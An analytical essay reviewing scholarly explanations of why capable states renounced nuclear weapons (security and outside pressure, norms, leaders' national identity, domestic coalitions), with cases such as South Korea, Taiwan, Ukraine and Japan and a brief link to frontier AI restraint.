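# Norms, National Identity and Domestic Coalitions in Nuclear Renunciation and AI Restraint

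## Why so few of the states able to build nuclear weapons did so

Nuclear renunciation is a state's decision to stop seeking nuclear weapons or to give up the option of building them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. Hymans (2006), in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, estimated that only about one in five states able to build the bomb had done so. Few early researchers expected the others to hold back, and political scientists still disagree about why they did.

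In June 1957 US intelligence analysts thought it nearly certain that a growing number of countries would get the bomb within ten years, according to a declassified text in the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. That year the National Planning Association, an American research body, ranked countries by their industry and technical manpower and found that twelve, including Belgium and Switzerland, could make a few plutonium weapons within five years. Yusuf (2009) collected these forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* and found most of them far too gloomy. In an election debate, John F. Kennedy spoke of 10, 15 or 20 nuclear nations by 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons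 and Non-Proliferation*, 2003).

The most often quoted forecast comes from the transcript of *The President's News Conference* (1963). President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and described a possible world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". He meant the total number of nuclear states, but later accounts, including Yusuf's, turned it into 15 to 25 new ones. His warning drew on a secret memorandum from a month earlier, in which the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

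Two of the eight had built a bomb by that date. China tested one in 1964, and Israel secretly built one in 1967. India exploded a device in 1974, and South Africa later made six weapons and then scrapped them. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden, all rich and technically advanced, never built any.

The forecasts may have gone wrong partly because they overlooked motivation, which McNamara had included in his own figures. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces his table, which lists each country's motivation beside the number of years it would need. Canada was one or two years from a first test, but its motivation was "very low". Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, was more than ten years away, with "moderate to high" motivation. Yusuf points out that Kennedy's public warning left motivation out, and many independent experts also assumed that countries able to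 build a bomb wanted one. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) finds a broader assumption behind such forecasts, that the number of nuclear-armed actors rises steadily as if by a law of history.

Some analysts' forecasts were more accurate. The intelligence estimate of June 1963, three months after Kennedy's news conference, was that the bomb would not spread widely in the next ten years, although more countries would be able to build it. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox had argued in 1962 that the right incentives could keep capable states from building the bomb. But Beaton changed his view after the Chinese test, and in 1966 he described how there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

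### What a weapons programme needs

Lack of knowledge was a smaller obstacle than outsiders tend to suppose. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California asked a handful of young physicists to design a bomb using only unclassified sources, and they had a credible design within three years, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025). The hard part is obtaining the explosive material. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, identifies highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the limiting factor.

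Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon. Plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb, forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the used fuel. To make material for a bomb, a state therefore needs either an enrichment plant or both a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

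The choice of reactor matters because it affects how much a state depends on foreign suppliers for fuel. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary, or light, water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. Light water also absorbs many of those neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium. In the 1950s and 1960s, a country without an enrichment plant had to buy it from one of a very few suppliers, chiefly the United States. The supplier could attach conditions or cut off the fuel. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, which a state may be able to mine at home.

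Many heavy-water reactors have a second advantage for a state that wants to keep a weapons option, which is that operators can change the fuel while the reactor is running. They can therefore remove it after a short time, when its plutonium is best suited to weapons. Changing the fuel in a light-water reactor requires shutting the reactor down and opening it, which is costly and easy to notice. Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but it is less convenient for a bomb when the fuel has stayed in for the usual period.

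A bomb is of little military use without a way to deliver it. When US analysts estimated other countries' nuclear prospects in 1961, they counted only weapons with compatible delivery systems as an operational capability (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, 1961). South Africa's first device, for example, was too large for an aircraft to deliver. Delivery systems also added to the cost. By a 1963 estimate, a state could acquire the means to make two simple weapons a year for no more than $180 million, a little under $1 billion in 2005 dollars, but advanced aircraft or missiles would cost much more on top of that.

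A state has a latent nuclear capability if it has the plants, materials and skills to build a bomb fairly quickly but has not decided to. Much of this capability can come from a civilian power programme, which is why governments wanted a treaty that covered civilian plants as well as weapons.

### The treaty, and what joining it means

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. They undertake not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons, and keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Taipei Times (2024) counted 191 members, 186 of them without nuclear weapons under the treaty; India, Israel and Pakistan never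 signed, and North Korea joined and later withdrew. A government that signs declares that it means to join and should not undercut the treaty in the meantime, but only ratification, often after a vote in parliament, binds the state to the terms. Egypt ratified thirteen years after signing. A non-nuclear member must also accept safeguards, under which it declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and inspectors check the declaration against records, measurements, seals and cameras. Inspectors cannot physically stop a state diverting material, but they can make it likelier that others will find out in time. After the discovery of Iraq's covert programme in 1991, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only in the states that accept it, about 140 by Asterisk's count. Enrichment and reprocessing remain lawful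 under inspection, so a member can obey every rule and still come close to a bomb.

Joining the treaty is thus different from stopping a weapons programme, and both differ from never starting one. Denmark, which the National Planning Association placed in its second tier of candidates in 1960, never started a programme. Argentina and Brazil ran programmes that might have led to weapons and declared in 1990 that they would abandon them, but Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995 and Brazil until 1998. Iraq was a member the whole time it was secretly working on a bomb. South Africa built an arsenal and destroyed it before joining. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union and joined as non-nuclear states (Scheinman 2021).

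*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) offers the best count of how far states went. Thirty-one are known to have at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen launched one (sixteen according to another summary of the paper), and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Most states never explored the idea, and about half of those that did stopped before launching a programme. Not every failed programme ended by choice, since UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's after the 1991 Gulf War.

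These differences matter because each step may have a different cause. A foreign threat may account for the start of a programme, a change of government for its end, and a supplier's conditions on reactor sales for a treaty ratification years later. Ratification is itself a serious commitment. Most states have legally renounced the bomb even though, as Herzog (2025) observes in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, doing so is risky for any state because no government can foresee the dangers of later decades.

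### Sagan's three models

When Sagan wrote in 1996, most American policymakers and scholars believed that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in another way. Sagan called this the security model and proposed two competing models.

Under the security model, a state whose rival gets the bomb must find a deterrent. A strong state builds its own, and a weaker one relies on a nuclear-armed ally. Nuclear weapons therefore spread from one rival to the next, from the United States to the Soviet Union, then to China, India and Pakistan. In this model, states refrain from building them when they face no threat, when the threat has faded, or when an ally deters it for them. The NPT helps by assuring each member that its neighbours are refraining too.

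The domestic politics model starts from people inside the state who gain or lose by a weapons programme, such as nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces and politicians in search of votes. Foreign threats serve mainly as opportunities for those who already want the bomb. India is Sagan's main case. The security model would predict that India would respond to the Chinese test of 1964 by rushing to build a weapon or consistently seeking a great power's protection, but its leaders did neither. They disagreed about whether to build a bomb. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought it too expensive, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one with much lower cost figures. India held its test in 1974, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was deeply unpopular. She made the decision with a small circle of advisers and nuclear scientists, and the defence minister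 learned of it ten days before the test. Public support for Gandhi rose by a third in the following month. Sagan grants that none of this proves a domestic motive, and Gandhi later denied having had one.

In the norms model, weapons are symbols that governments acquire because they believe a proper modern state has them. Sagan compares armies and their weapons in this respect to flags, national airlines and Olympic teams. In the 1960s a nuclear test brought prestige, but Sagan argues that by the 1990s the NPT had made treaty membership the source of prestige instead. His main cases are France for the earlier period and Ukraine for the later one. He also holds that the norm against acquiring the bomb needed the backing of the most powerful states, which expected to benefit from it.

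Sagan's criticism of the evidence for the security model may be the most useful part of the article for the study of renunciation. He argues that histories favouring the model rest largely on leaders' stated motives and on the appearance of a threat at about the time of a decision. Leaders have an interest in presenting their choices as service to the nation. And a historian who works backwards from the decision will nearly always find some threat that "must" have caused it or, where a state gave up the bomb, some improvement in its surroundings that "must" have made this safe.

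South Africa's nuclear programme can be explained by outside threats or by domestic politics. President F.W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had built its weapons against Soviet expansion in southern Africa, and pointed to the Cuban forces that arrived in Angola from 1975. But preliminary research on nuclear devices had begun in 1971, and the prime minister approved the construction of a few in 1974, before the Cubans arrived. Sagan thinks the early work was meant to produce explosives for mining and was championed by the nuclear and mining industries. De Klerk also attributed the dismantling to fading threats, including the end of the Cold War. But he had asked for a report on dismantling the weapons in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, and officials burned the programme's records before announcing that it had existed. Sagan infers that the government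 feared leaving a bomb to the African National Congress, which was likely to come to power.

The dates weaken de Klerk's account of why the program began more than his account of why it ended. The agreement on Namibia's independence, another of the changes he cited, was reached in 1988, so the threat had already begun to recede when the request for a report went out. The burned papers are consistent with fear of the next government, but they do not show that this fear outweighed everything else.

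Sagan's warning applies equally to the rival models. Someone who works backwards from a renunciation can find a norm that "must" have influenced the government, or a business lobby that "must" have put pressure on it, as easily as a threat that disappeared. Sagan proposed studying how governments reached their decisions internally and testing each explanation against its competitors. Sagan accepts that the security model best explains the largest number of decisions to build the bomb, but holds that different cases have different causes.

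### Four explanations of restraint

Later work has turned these models into four positions on why states renounce nuclear weapons. The first adds outside pressure to the security explanation. It holds that states forgo the bomb because they face no threat that requires it, an ally protects them, or stronger states threaten or reward them. Great Decisions (2026) gives a mild version, in which countries restrict themselves voluntarily because they feel safer that way. The second position holds that officials came to accept a norm, a shared expectation that a respectable state does not acquire nuclear weapons.

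The other two look further inside the state. Hymans argues that the leader's idea of the nation is decisive, and that the dangerous leaders combine fear of an outside enemy with great pride in the nation's standing. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that the ruling coalition matters. Coalitions that depend on foreign trade and investment tend to reject the bomb, while those that want to close the economy off are more willing to consider it.

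The dispute has recently become relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the effort to build their successors. Robichaud suggests that computing power might serve as a choke point much as enriched uranium and plutonium do, and asks whether norms of precaution could form around powerful AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the opposite case, that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology and that most of its uses will be commercial. Neither argument explains what would make a capable government want to hold back. If states gave up the bomb mainly because others protected or threatened them, restraint in AI would probably need similar guarantees and threats. If voters, leaders or business interests at home were a large part of the reason, they might also lead a state to stay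 out of a race for frontier AI that it had the means to enter.

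## The case that security and outside pressure explain renunciation

Early versions of the security explanation implied that many more countries would build the bomb than did, and by the 2000s many scholars had turned to norms, leaders and economic interests instead. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) tried to revise the security explanation to fix this problem. They argue that earlier writers considered either what a state wanted or what other states did to stop it, and that the outcome depends on both.

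### Wanting the bomb and being able to build it

In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the gain in security from having the bomb exceeds the cost of the programme. Its opportunity depends on its enemies, who may attack before the bomb is ready. An enemy has reason to attack if a war now would harm it less than living with a nuclear-armed rival later. The threat of attack is then credible, and a government may drop its programme even if no one has voiced the threat.

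Debs and Monteiro use Brazil as an example of a state that had no security reason to continue toward a bomb. By the 1980s it had plenty of uranium and could make weapons-grade material, and its leaders wanted international prestige, but it never built a weapon. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Debs and Monteiro find no state that acquired the bomb without believing it was in serious danger.

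A militarily weak state has more to gain from the bomb than a strong one, but it is less able to deter an attack on its nuclear plants. A state without allies therefore gets the bomb only if it is both strong and in serious danger, which is rare. The Soviet Union was in that position before its first nuclear test in 1949. Some senior US officials wanted to attack it before then, but a war would have caused very heavy losses. Iraq was weak and isolated, and its enemies kept it from getting the bomb with air strikes, sanctions and finally an invasion. According to Debs and Monteiro, no weak state without a great-power protector has ever acquired nuclear weapons.

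An ally can remove the reason for a nuclear programme by reliably defending the state, as proponents of the security explanation think the United States did for Japan. An unreliable ally may have the opposite effect, because its presence discourages enemies from attacking the programme while doubts about its loyalty give the state a reason to continue. Proponents explain Pakistan's case this way, since it built the bomb in the late 1980s under US protection that it did not expect to last. In 1974 its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had said that Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms.

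The ally can also threaten to leave. Debs and Monteiro argue that this threat works only on states too weak to protect their programmes alone. A stronger state could continue its programme without the ally, so the ally has to offer it more, such as troops, public pledges or nuclear weapons stationed on its soil.

### Sanctions that deter without being used

The threat of losing aid or trade is harder to assess, because when it works, no sanctions are imposed. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since Congress made the threat credible by law in the late 1970s, US sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way. Governments that depend heavily on the United States expect sanctions to hurt, so they avoid weapons work. Those that go ahead tend to be the ones that think they can withstand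 sanctions. Anyone who judges the policy only by the sanctions imposed will therefore see mostly failures.

The decline in new weapons programmes fits this argument. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. Miller also found that states more dependent on the United States were more likely to abstain. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9*, called the case for the effect of sanctions convincing.

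But a state that relies on US aid often relies on US troops as well, and may trade heavily with the West. It could forgo nuclear weapons because it fears sanctions, because it feels safe, or because its exporters want to avoid disrupting trade, and the correlation between dependence on the United States and renunciation would look much the same. Records of what US officials threatened and how other governments replied are better evidence of the effect of threats.

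### How the United States stopped South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 soldiers from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, a military ruler facing a hostile North Korea, came to doubt that the United States would defend his country and began a secret nuclear weapons programme. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) collects declassified US records of what followed. In late 1974 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, received a report that Park had told scientists to build bombs by 1977. South Korea was also negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada, which together could have given it plutonium from fuel that the United States did not control.

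The suppliers also had leverage. Canada dropped talks on selling South Korea a research reactor and said it would sell a power reactor only if South Korea ratified the NPT. Jang, in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, finds that this pressure was decisive, since the South Korean government had agreed by early March 1975 to ratify, before the United States applied much pressure. Ratification did not end the programme. South Korea signed the contract for the French plant in April, the same month it joined the treaty.

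In August the US ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Korean government to cancel the plant. He could warn that Congress would otherwise refuse the export loans meant to pay for the country's nuclear power stations. South Korean ministers replied that the plant was for research and training, and asked why Japan could have a much larger one. They refused in September and again in October. That month a senior US official told the South Korean ambassador in Washington that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called the point "devastating" and admitted that his government might have to cancel.

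Kissinger's advisers saw an "element of bluff" in South Korea's refusals, and in early December he decided to press harder. The South Koreans now asked what nuclear help they could expect if they gave up the plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). They also could not rely on their French supplier. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) shows that the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted US missile technology for France's own arsenal and withheld his approval of the plant. South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976.

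Outside pressure clearly stopped this purchase, but several kinds were present in the same few months, and it is less clear which mattered most. Choi and Lee think the South Koreans gave up when they saw that France would not deliver. They also describe a bargain, in which Park held out for compensation and President Gerald Ford assured him that US troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. Debs and Monteiro credit the renewed guarantees. Others stress the threat of abandonment, while Solingen stresses the country's dependence on a world market led by the United States.

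Interest in a bomb also continued after the French contract ended. In July 1975 two White House aides had warned that the "basic incentives" for a weapons programme would remain even if the United States blocked the plant. Park suspended the whole programme in December 1976, but Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes some later activity, partly in response to plans by the United States to withdraw its nuclear weapons and more of its troops. According to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020), the institutes working on nuclear weapons and missiles stayed open until Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, closed them in 1982.

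### How the United States stopped Taiwan

Taiwan took longer. Its government feared China and saw the United States, its protector, improving relations with Beijing. In 1972 US intelligence judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a bomb, but would probably not test one because it could not risk losing US support. A research reactor bought from Canada could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) traces a series of promises that US officials pressed Taiwan to make and then found inadequate.

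In 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister told American visitors that his government had dropped the idea of a reprocessing plant. By 1976 US officials had what they considered conclusive evidence of a secret effort to acquire the technology. They protested, and Taiwan promised not to do any reprocessing. Early in 1977 inspectors found more suspicious work, so the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan redirect its nuclear research towards producing power, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed. In 1978 a US team found signs of secret uranium enrichment. Chiang promised again, but complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

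The CIA had meanwhile recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear research establishment. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's main nuclear institute, vanished with his family. Soon afterwards US officials visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. The hot cell broke Taiwan's earlier promises, though Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. The Reagan administration made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the research reactor.

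This is strong evidence that a protector can stop a dependent state from building the bomb against the wishes of at least some of its officials. Doing so took fifteen years of inspections, spying and new threats. Chiang's complaint suggests that the method would not work on many other governments, and Burr notes that the United States lacked the same power over India's and Pakistan's nuclear programmes.

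### Security behind politics and norms

Defenders of the security explanation can accept that domestic politics and norms matter. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, acknowledges that officials fight over nuclear policy and that norms influence them, but argues that security concerns influence who wins and which norms a government can safely follow. For example, Sagan attributed India's slow path to its 1974 test to quarrels among its leaders. Farago responds that these leaders asked the superpowers for protection against China and did not get satisfactory guarantees, which strengthened the supporters of the bomb.

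Farago's fullest example is Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini, supreme leader after the 1979 revolution, held that nuclear weapons were incompatible with the Islamic idea of a just war. He froze reactor contracts with German and French companies and cut the staff of the atomic energy organisation, although some of his colleagues thought Iran needed the bomb. Iraq invaded in 1980 and later used chemical weapons, and the superpowers and other countries kept supporting it. In 1984 Iran asked the German company to finish the reactors at Bushehr. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan visited Iran in 1986 and 1987, which led to the sale of uranium-enrichment centrifuges. In October 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, said that the world's moral teachings are "not very effective when war reaches a serious position".

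The sequence of events supports Farago, with some reservations. Khomeini's restraint lasted about four years after the invasion, so his objection had some independent effect. Rafsanjani was speaking four years after the programme resumed, and the programme's first step was a request to finish power reactors. The evidence of a military purpose is stronger for the later 1980s than for 1984.

Argentina fits Farago's argument less well. Sagan credits the country's return to democracy in 1983 with ending its nuclear ambitions. Farago replies that defeat by Britain in the Falklands War had helped to bring down the military government, and that tensions with other countries eased under the new one. But this means that the change of government improved Argentina's security, even if a military defeat helped to cause that change.

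Debs and Monteiro make a similar argument against the other explanations. They point out that the superpowers promoted the NPT largely to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, so what looks like the spread of a norm may be coercion by strong states. They add that leaders' ideas about their nation must have some connection with its actual enemies and allies. That is plausible, but it does not show that two leaders facing the same enemy would make the same choice.

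### Where the explanation is weak

Some threatened states renounced the bomb without a security guarantee. Sweden was officially neutral and feared the Soviet Union, so Debs and Monteiro have to argue that it came to expect US help anyway. Egypt ratified the NPT even though neighboring Israel had nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro's theory can explain why a weak, unprotected state would fail to finish a bomb, but it is less useful for explaining why such a state would give up the option by treaty when it could have kept it.

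Britain and France built the bomb although they belonged to NATO, and Israel built it despite US threats. Debs and Monteiro answer that an ally's protection is enough only if it covers all of the state's security goals, and that France wanted more freedom to pursue its own foreign policy. West Germany, also in NATO, gave up its nuclear ambitions because the Soviet Union reacted strongly to them and the United States, afraid of being drawn into a war, pressured it. The comparison is useful, but France's wish for independence from its protector is close to the national pride that Hymans and the norms scholars study.

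The hardest problem is saying in advance how much danger, or how much doubt about an ally, should lead a state to build the bomb. Debs and Monteiro have rules for classifying a state's relative power and whether it had a protector, but their claim that no weak, unprotected state has built the bomb still depends on judgements about particular countries. They count Pakistan as having a protector, and argue that North Korea could deter an attack by threatening South Korea with conventional weapons.

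Farago's idea of security is broader still. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its programme in return for aid and better relations, and Farago calls this a security decision because the deal would help the regime survive an economic crisis. Farago also counts South Africa's dismantling of its weapons as a security decision, because the government feared they would fall into untrustworthy hands after apartheid. Sagan cites the same fear as a domestic motive. If security includes a government's survival at home and its distrust of its successors, few decisions could count against the theory.

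An observer who knew only how threatened, strong and well protected Taiwan and Pakistan were could not have predicted which of them would succeed in building the bomb. Both were weaker than their main enemy, and both doubted that the United States would go on protecting them. Taiwan had to accept intrusive US inspections. Pakistan, whose help the United States needed against the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s, did not, and it built the bomb.

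## The case that states absorbed a norm against acquiring the bomb

Scholars who explain nuclear renunciation by norms start from the possibility that a government may reject nuclear weapons because it thinks them wrong for the kind of country it governs, whatever the balance of threats and penalties. This reasoning is hard to identify in the record because an official who asks what a country like theirs does in such a situation may reach the same decision as one who weighs the bomb's benefits and drawbacks.

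A norm can affect a nuclear decision by changing what a bomb signals about the state that has it. In the 1960s a nuclear test brought prestige, so officials who wanted their country to resemble the states they admired had a reason to build a bomb. By the 1990s prestige came from treaty membership, which gave such officials a reason to abstain. The norm also changes which arguments ministers can make to each other. Once a government has publicly promised not to acquire the bomb, a minister who wants one must explain why the country should break its word, while opponents only have to defend existing policy.

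Such a norm can spread through power as well as moral conviction. Sagan compares it with the ban on the slave trade, which religious and liberal campaigns began but which needed the British navy to become an international rule. The nuclear norm later constrained the powerful states that had backed it. In January 1995 the Clinton administration dropped its demand that a nuclear test ban treaty let members leave after ten years. Pentagon officials wanted the clause, but senior officials had come to believe that non-nuclear states thought it illegitimate and might refuse to make the NPT permanent. The administration was acting in its own interest, but the clause endangered the NPT's extension only because other governments considered it improper.

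### France and Ukraine

France began work on nuclear weapons before the Suez crisis of 1956, which the usual security account of the French bomb treats as a major cause. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France started secret weapons research in December 1954, and in May 1955 the defence ministry agreed to pay for a prototype. During the crisis, a Soviet nuclear threat and American economic pressure made France withdraw its forces from Egypt. Britain also had to withdraw, even though it already had nuclear weapons.

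Sagan finds a better explanation for the French bomb in France's loss of standing after the Second World War and during its retreat from empire. The stated purpose of the country's first five-year atomic plan, in 1951, was to keep France "an important country" in ten years' time. Charles de Gaulle, who led France from 1958, was confident during both the Berlin crisis of that year and the Cuban crisis of 1962 that the Soviet Union would not attack NATO in Europe, even though French nuclear forces were not yet operational. After reading a strategist's book on nuclear doctrine, he thanked the writer and replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

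De Gaulle also made the security argument, asking President Dwight Eisenhower in 1959 whether future American presidents would risk their own cities to save Paris. Sagan answers that West Germany, Italy, Belgium and others had as much reason to ask this and did not build a bomb. But the comparison is also a problem for the norms model, because the bomb conferred prestige when those countries made their choices too. Prestige can explain the French decision only together with something particular to France, such as its leaders' determination to recover a lost position.

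Ukraine inherited about 2,500 tactical and 1,500 strategic nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 (Long and Grillot 2000, *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies*). It had a history of Russian domination and a continuing dispute over Crimea, and prominent scholars of the security school urged it to keep the arsenal. Public support for keeping the weapons rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. But Ukraine's parliament voted in November 1994 to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and the last weapons had left the country by June 1996.

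According to Sagan, the norm first appealed to Ukrainian politicians because it was useful to them. In early 1990, while still part of the Soviet Union, Ukraine tried to join the NPT to show that it had its own foreign policy. That July its parliament voted 355 to 4, with little debate, for a declaration of sovereignty that included a promise not to keep, make or acquire nuclear weapons. Conservative communists held most of the seats, and many of them later wanted to keep the arsenal, but by then they had to argue for breaking an international commitment. Even many of the more hawkish analysts asked only to keep the weapons until Ukraine found another source of security.

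Sagan also argues that, because of the treaty, a nuclear Ukraine would have joined dissenters such as India and Pakistan and outcasts such as Iraq and North Korea, rather than France and China. Officials in Kyiv argued that renunciation was the better way to gain standing. Economic pressure from the United States and its allies was also critical, and Sagan argues that the treaty made it easier for those states to threaten penalties together. In his account, it also made it easier for Ukrainians to accept American money for dismantling the weapons, because they could regard the payments as help in keeping a commitment rather than as a foreign government buying their arsenal.

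The hawks' retreat to arguing for a temporary arsenal is the most telling detail in this account, because it shows that a norm changed their arguments without changing their goals. Sagan admits that nobody can know whether Ukraine would have disarmed without the treaty.

Farago accepts that norms had changed since de Gaulle's time and that this contributed to Ukraine's decision, but replies that security assurances were crucial. The Ukrainian government insisted on having them in an international document and received them in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Russia's willingness to treat Ukraine as a separate state was vital to the talks. Farago adds that Ukrainians did not then regard Russia as an enemy they needed nuclear weapons to deter. Both the norm and Ukraine's security interest favored giving up the weapons, so the case cannot show which was stronger. Farago finds that governments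 put security first in India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea, where the two conflicted.

Ukraine's insistence on the memorandum shows that it did not consider treaty membership enough. But the memorandum committed the other signatories to respect Ukraine's borders, not to defend it. A government that judged only by military protection would have found this a poor exchange for a deterrent. However, Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine was giving up weapons it could not yet fire.

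Long and Grillot try to join the two explanations. They assume that every state wants to survive and argue that leaders' beliefs about where their country belongs shape how they seek safety. Ukraine's leaders believed that membership of the Western community would protect the country and that the West would be more likely to accept it without nuclear weapons. South Africa's white governments had also thought of their country as Western since the 1940s. They built the bomb partly to make the United States afraid to abandon them, and dismantled it when they concluded that the West would not accept a nuclear-armed South Africa after the Cold War. The argument explains both countries' aims. But if the same identity led South Africa first to build the bomb and then to disarm, something else must have changed its policy, and Long and Grillot attribute that change to the country's surroundings.

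### Persuasion, conformity and identification

If norms restrain governments, it matters how deeply officials hold them. In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee (2009) uses social psychology to distinguish three outcomes that look alike from outside, and applies the distinction to Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. In persuasion, officials' preferences change. In social conformity, their preferences stay the same, but they forgo the bomb to gain approval or avoid disapproval. In identification, they follow another country that matters to them, because they want to or out of habit.

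The definitions imply different behaviour once the social reward for restraint disappears.

| Outcome | Why officials refrain | If other states stop rewarding restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | They no longer see the bomb as desirable | They continue to refrain |
| Social conformity | They value approval or fear disapproval | They reconsider the bomb |
| Identification | They follow a country that matters to them | They do what that country now does or favours |

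A treaty signature is compatible with all three, and so are fifty years of compliance if the rewards last that long. They are easiest to tell apart when approval becomes less valuable or the admired country changes its policy, but few governments able to build a bomb have faced either change. Conformity is also hard to separate from outside pressure, because the same foreign governments often impose both social penalties, such as embarrassment at a conference, and material ones, such as the loss of a reactor contract.

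Rublee finds persuasion the most compelling reason for Japan's nuclear restraint, according to *Social psychology can be used to understand nuclear restraint* (2008), a summary of the research. Japanese policymakers had changed their idea of what makes a state successful. They valued the NPT because it advanced a norm they believed in, and did not expect it to stop every other country from seeking the bomb. Rublee finds that identification also played a part, since the Japanese had come to define their country in relation to the United States in politics, economics and even social life, as well as in defence.

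Across the five cases, Rublee leans towards persuasion as the explanation, arguing that most elites accepted the norm as they rethought what made a state successful. In Japan, Sweden and Germany, peace campaigners could use elections and a free press to turn the norm against politicians who favoured a bomb. Rublee argues that export controls and sanctions slowed the Egyptian and Libyan programmes, and that the leaders ended them after accepting the foreign judgement that nuclear weapons were inappropriate and too expensive.

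Libya's decision to give up the bomb is hard to attribute to persuasion. It abandoned its secret programme in December 2003 after years under sanctions, and the United States and Britain rewarded it with better relations. Social conformity or outside pressure would have produced the same decision. Believing that the bomb costs too much is also different from believing that a respectable state should not have one, since more money or a cheaper design could remove the objection to cost.

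### How a norm reaches the people who decide

Rublee argues that a treaty could influence a cabinet partly by helping campaigners at home. In the democracies, conservatives and some military officers had presented nuclear weapons as the next technical step for any modern army. Peace groups replied that the bomb would make their country look aggressive and set it against world opinion. The international norm strengthened their case, because opponents could no longer dismiss it as naive or eccentric. Even ministers who did not share the campaigners' convictions could see that a weapons programme would now lose them votes.

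A second route is consistency, since people want to act in line with what they have already said and want others to see them do so. Rublee thinks signing the NPT largely closed the nuclear option for Japan for this reason. But Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and did not ratify it until 1976, and six more years of argument would probably not have been needed if signing had settled the question. Ukraine's 1990 declaration fits the idea well, perhaps better than Japan does, because many of the deputies it later bound had voted for it without much thought.

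The norm can also become part of a government's routine. Sagan points out that negotiations and review conferences create jobs in foreign and defence ministries for officials whose careers depend on the treaty, and that beliefs about proper behaviour may become domestic rules. These officials may defend restraint long after the ministers who chose it have left office. It is then hard to tell whether the norm is influencing the state or an interest group is defending its work.

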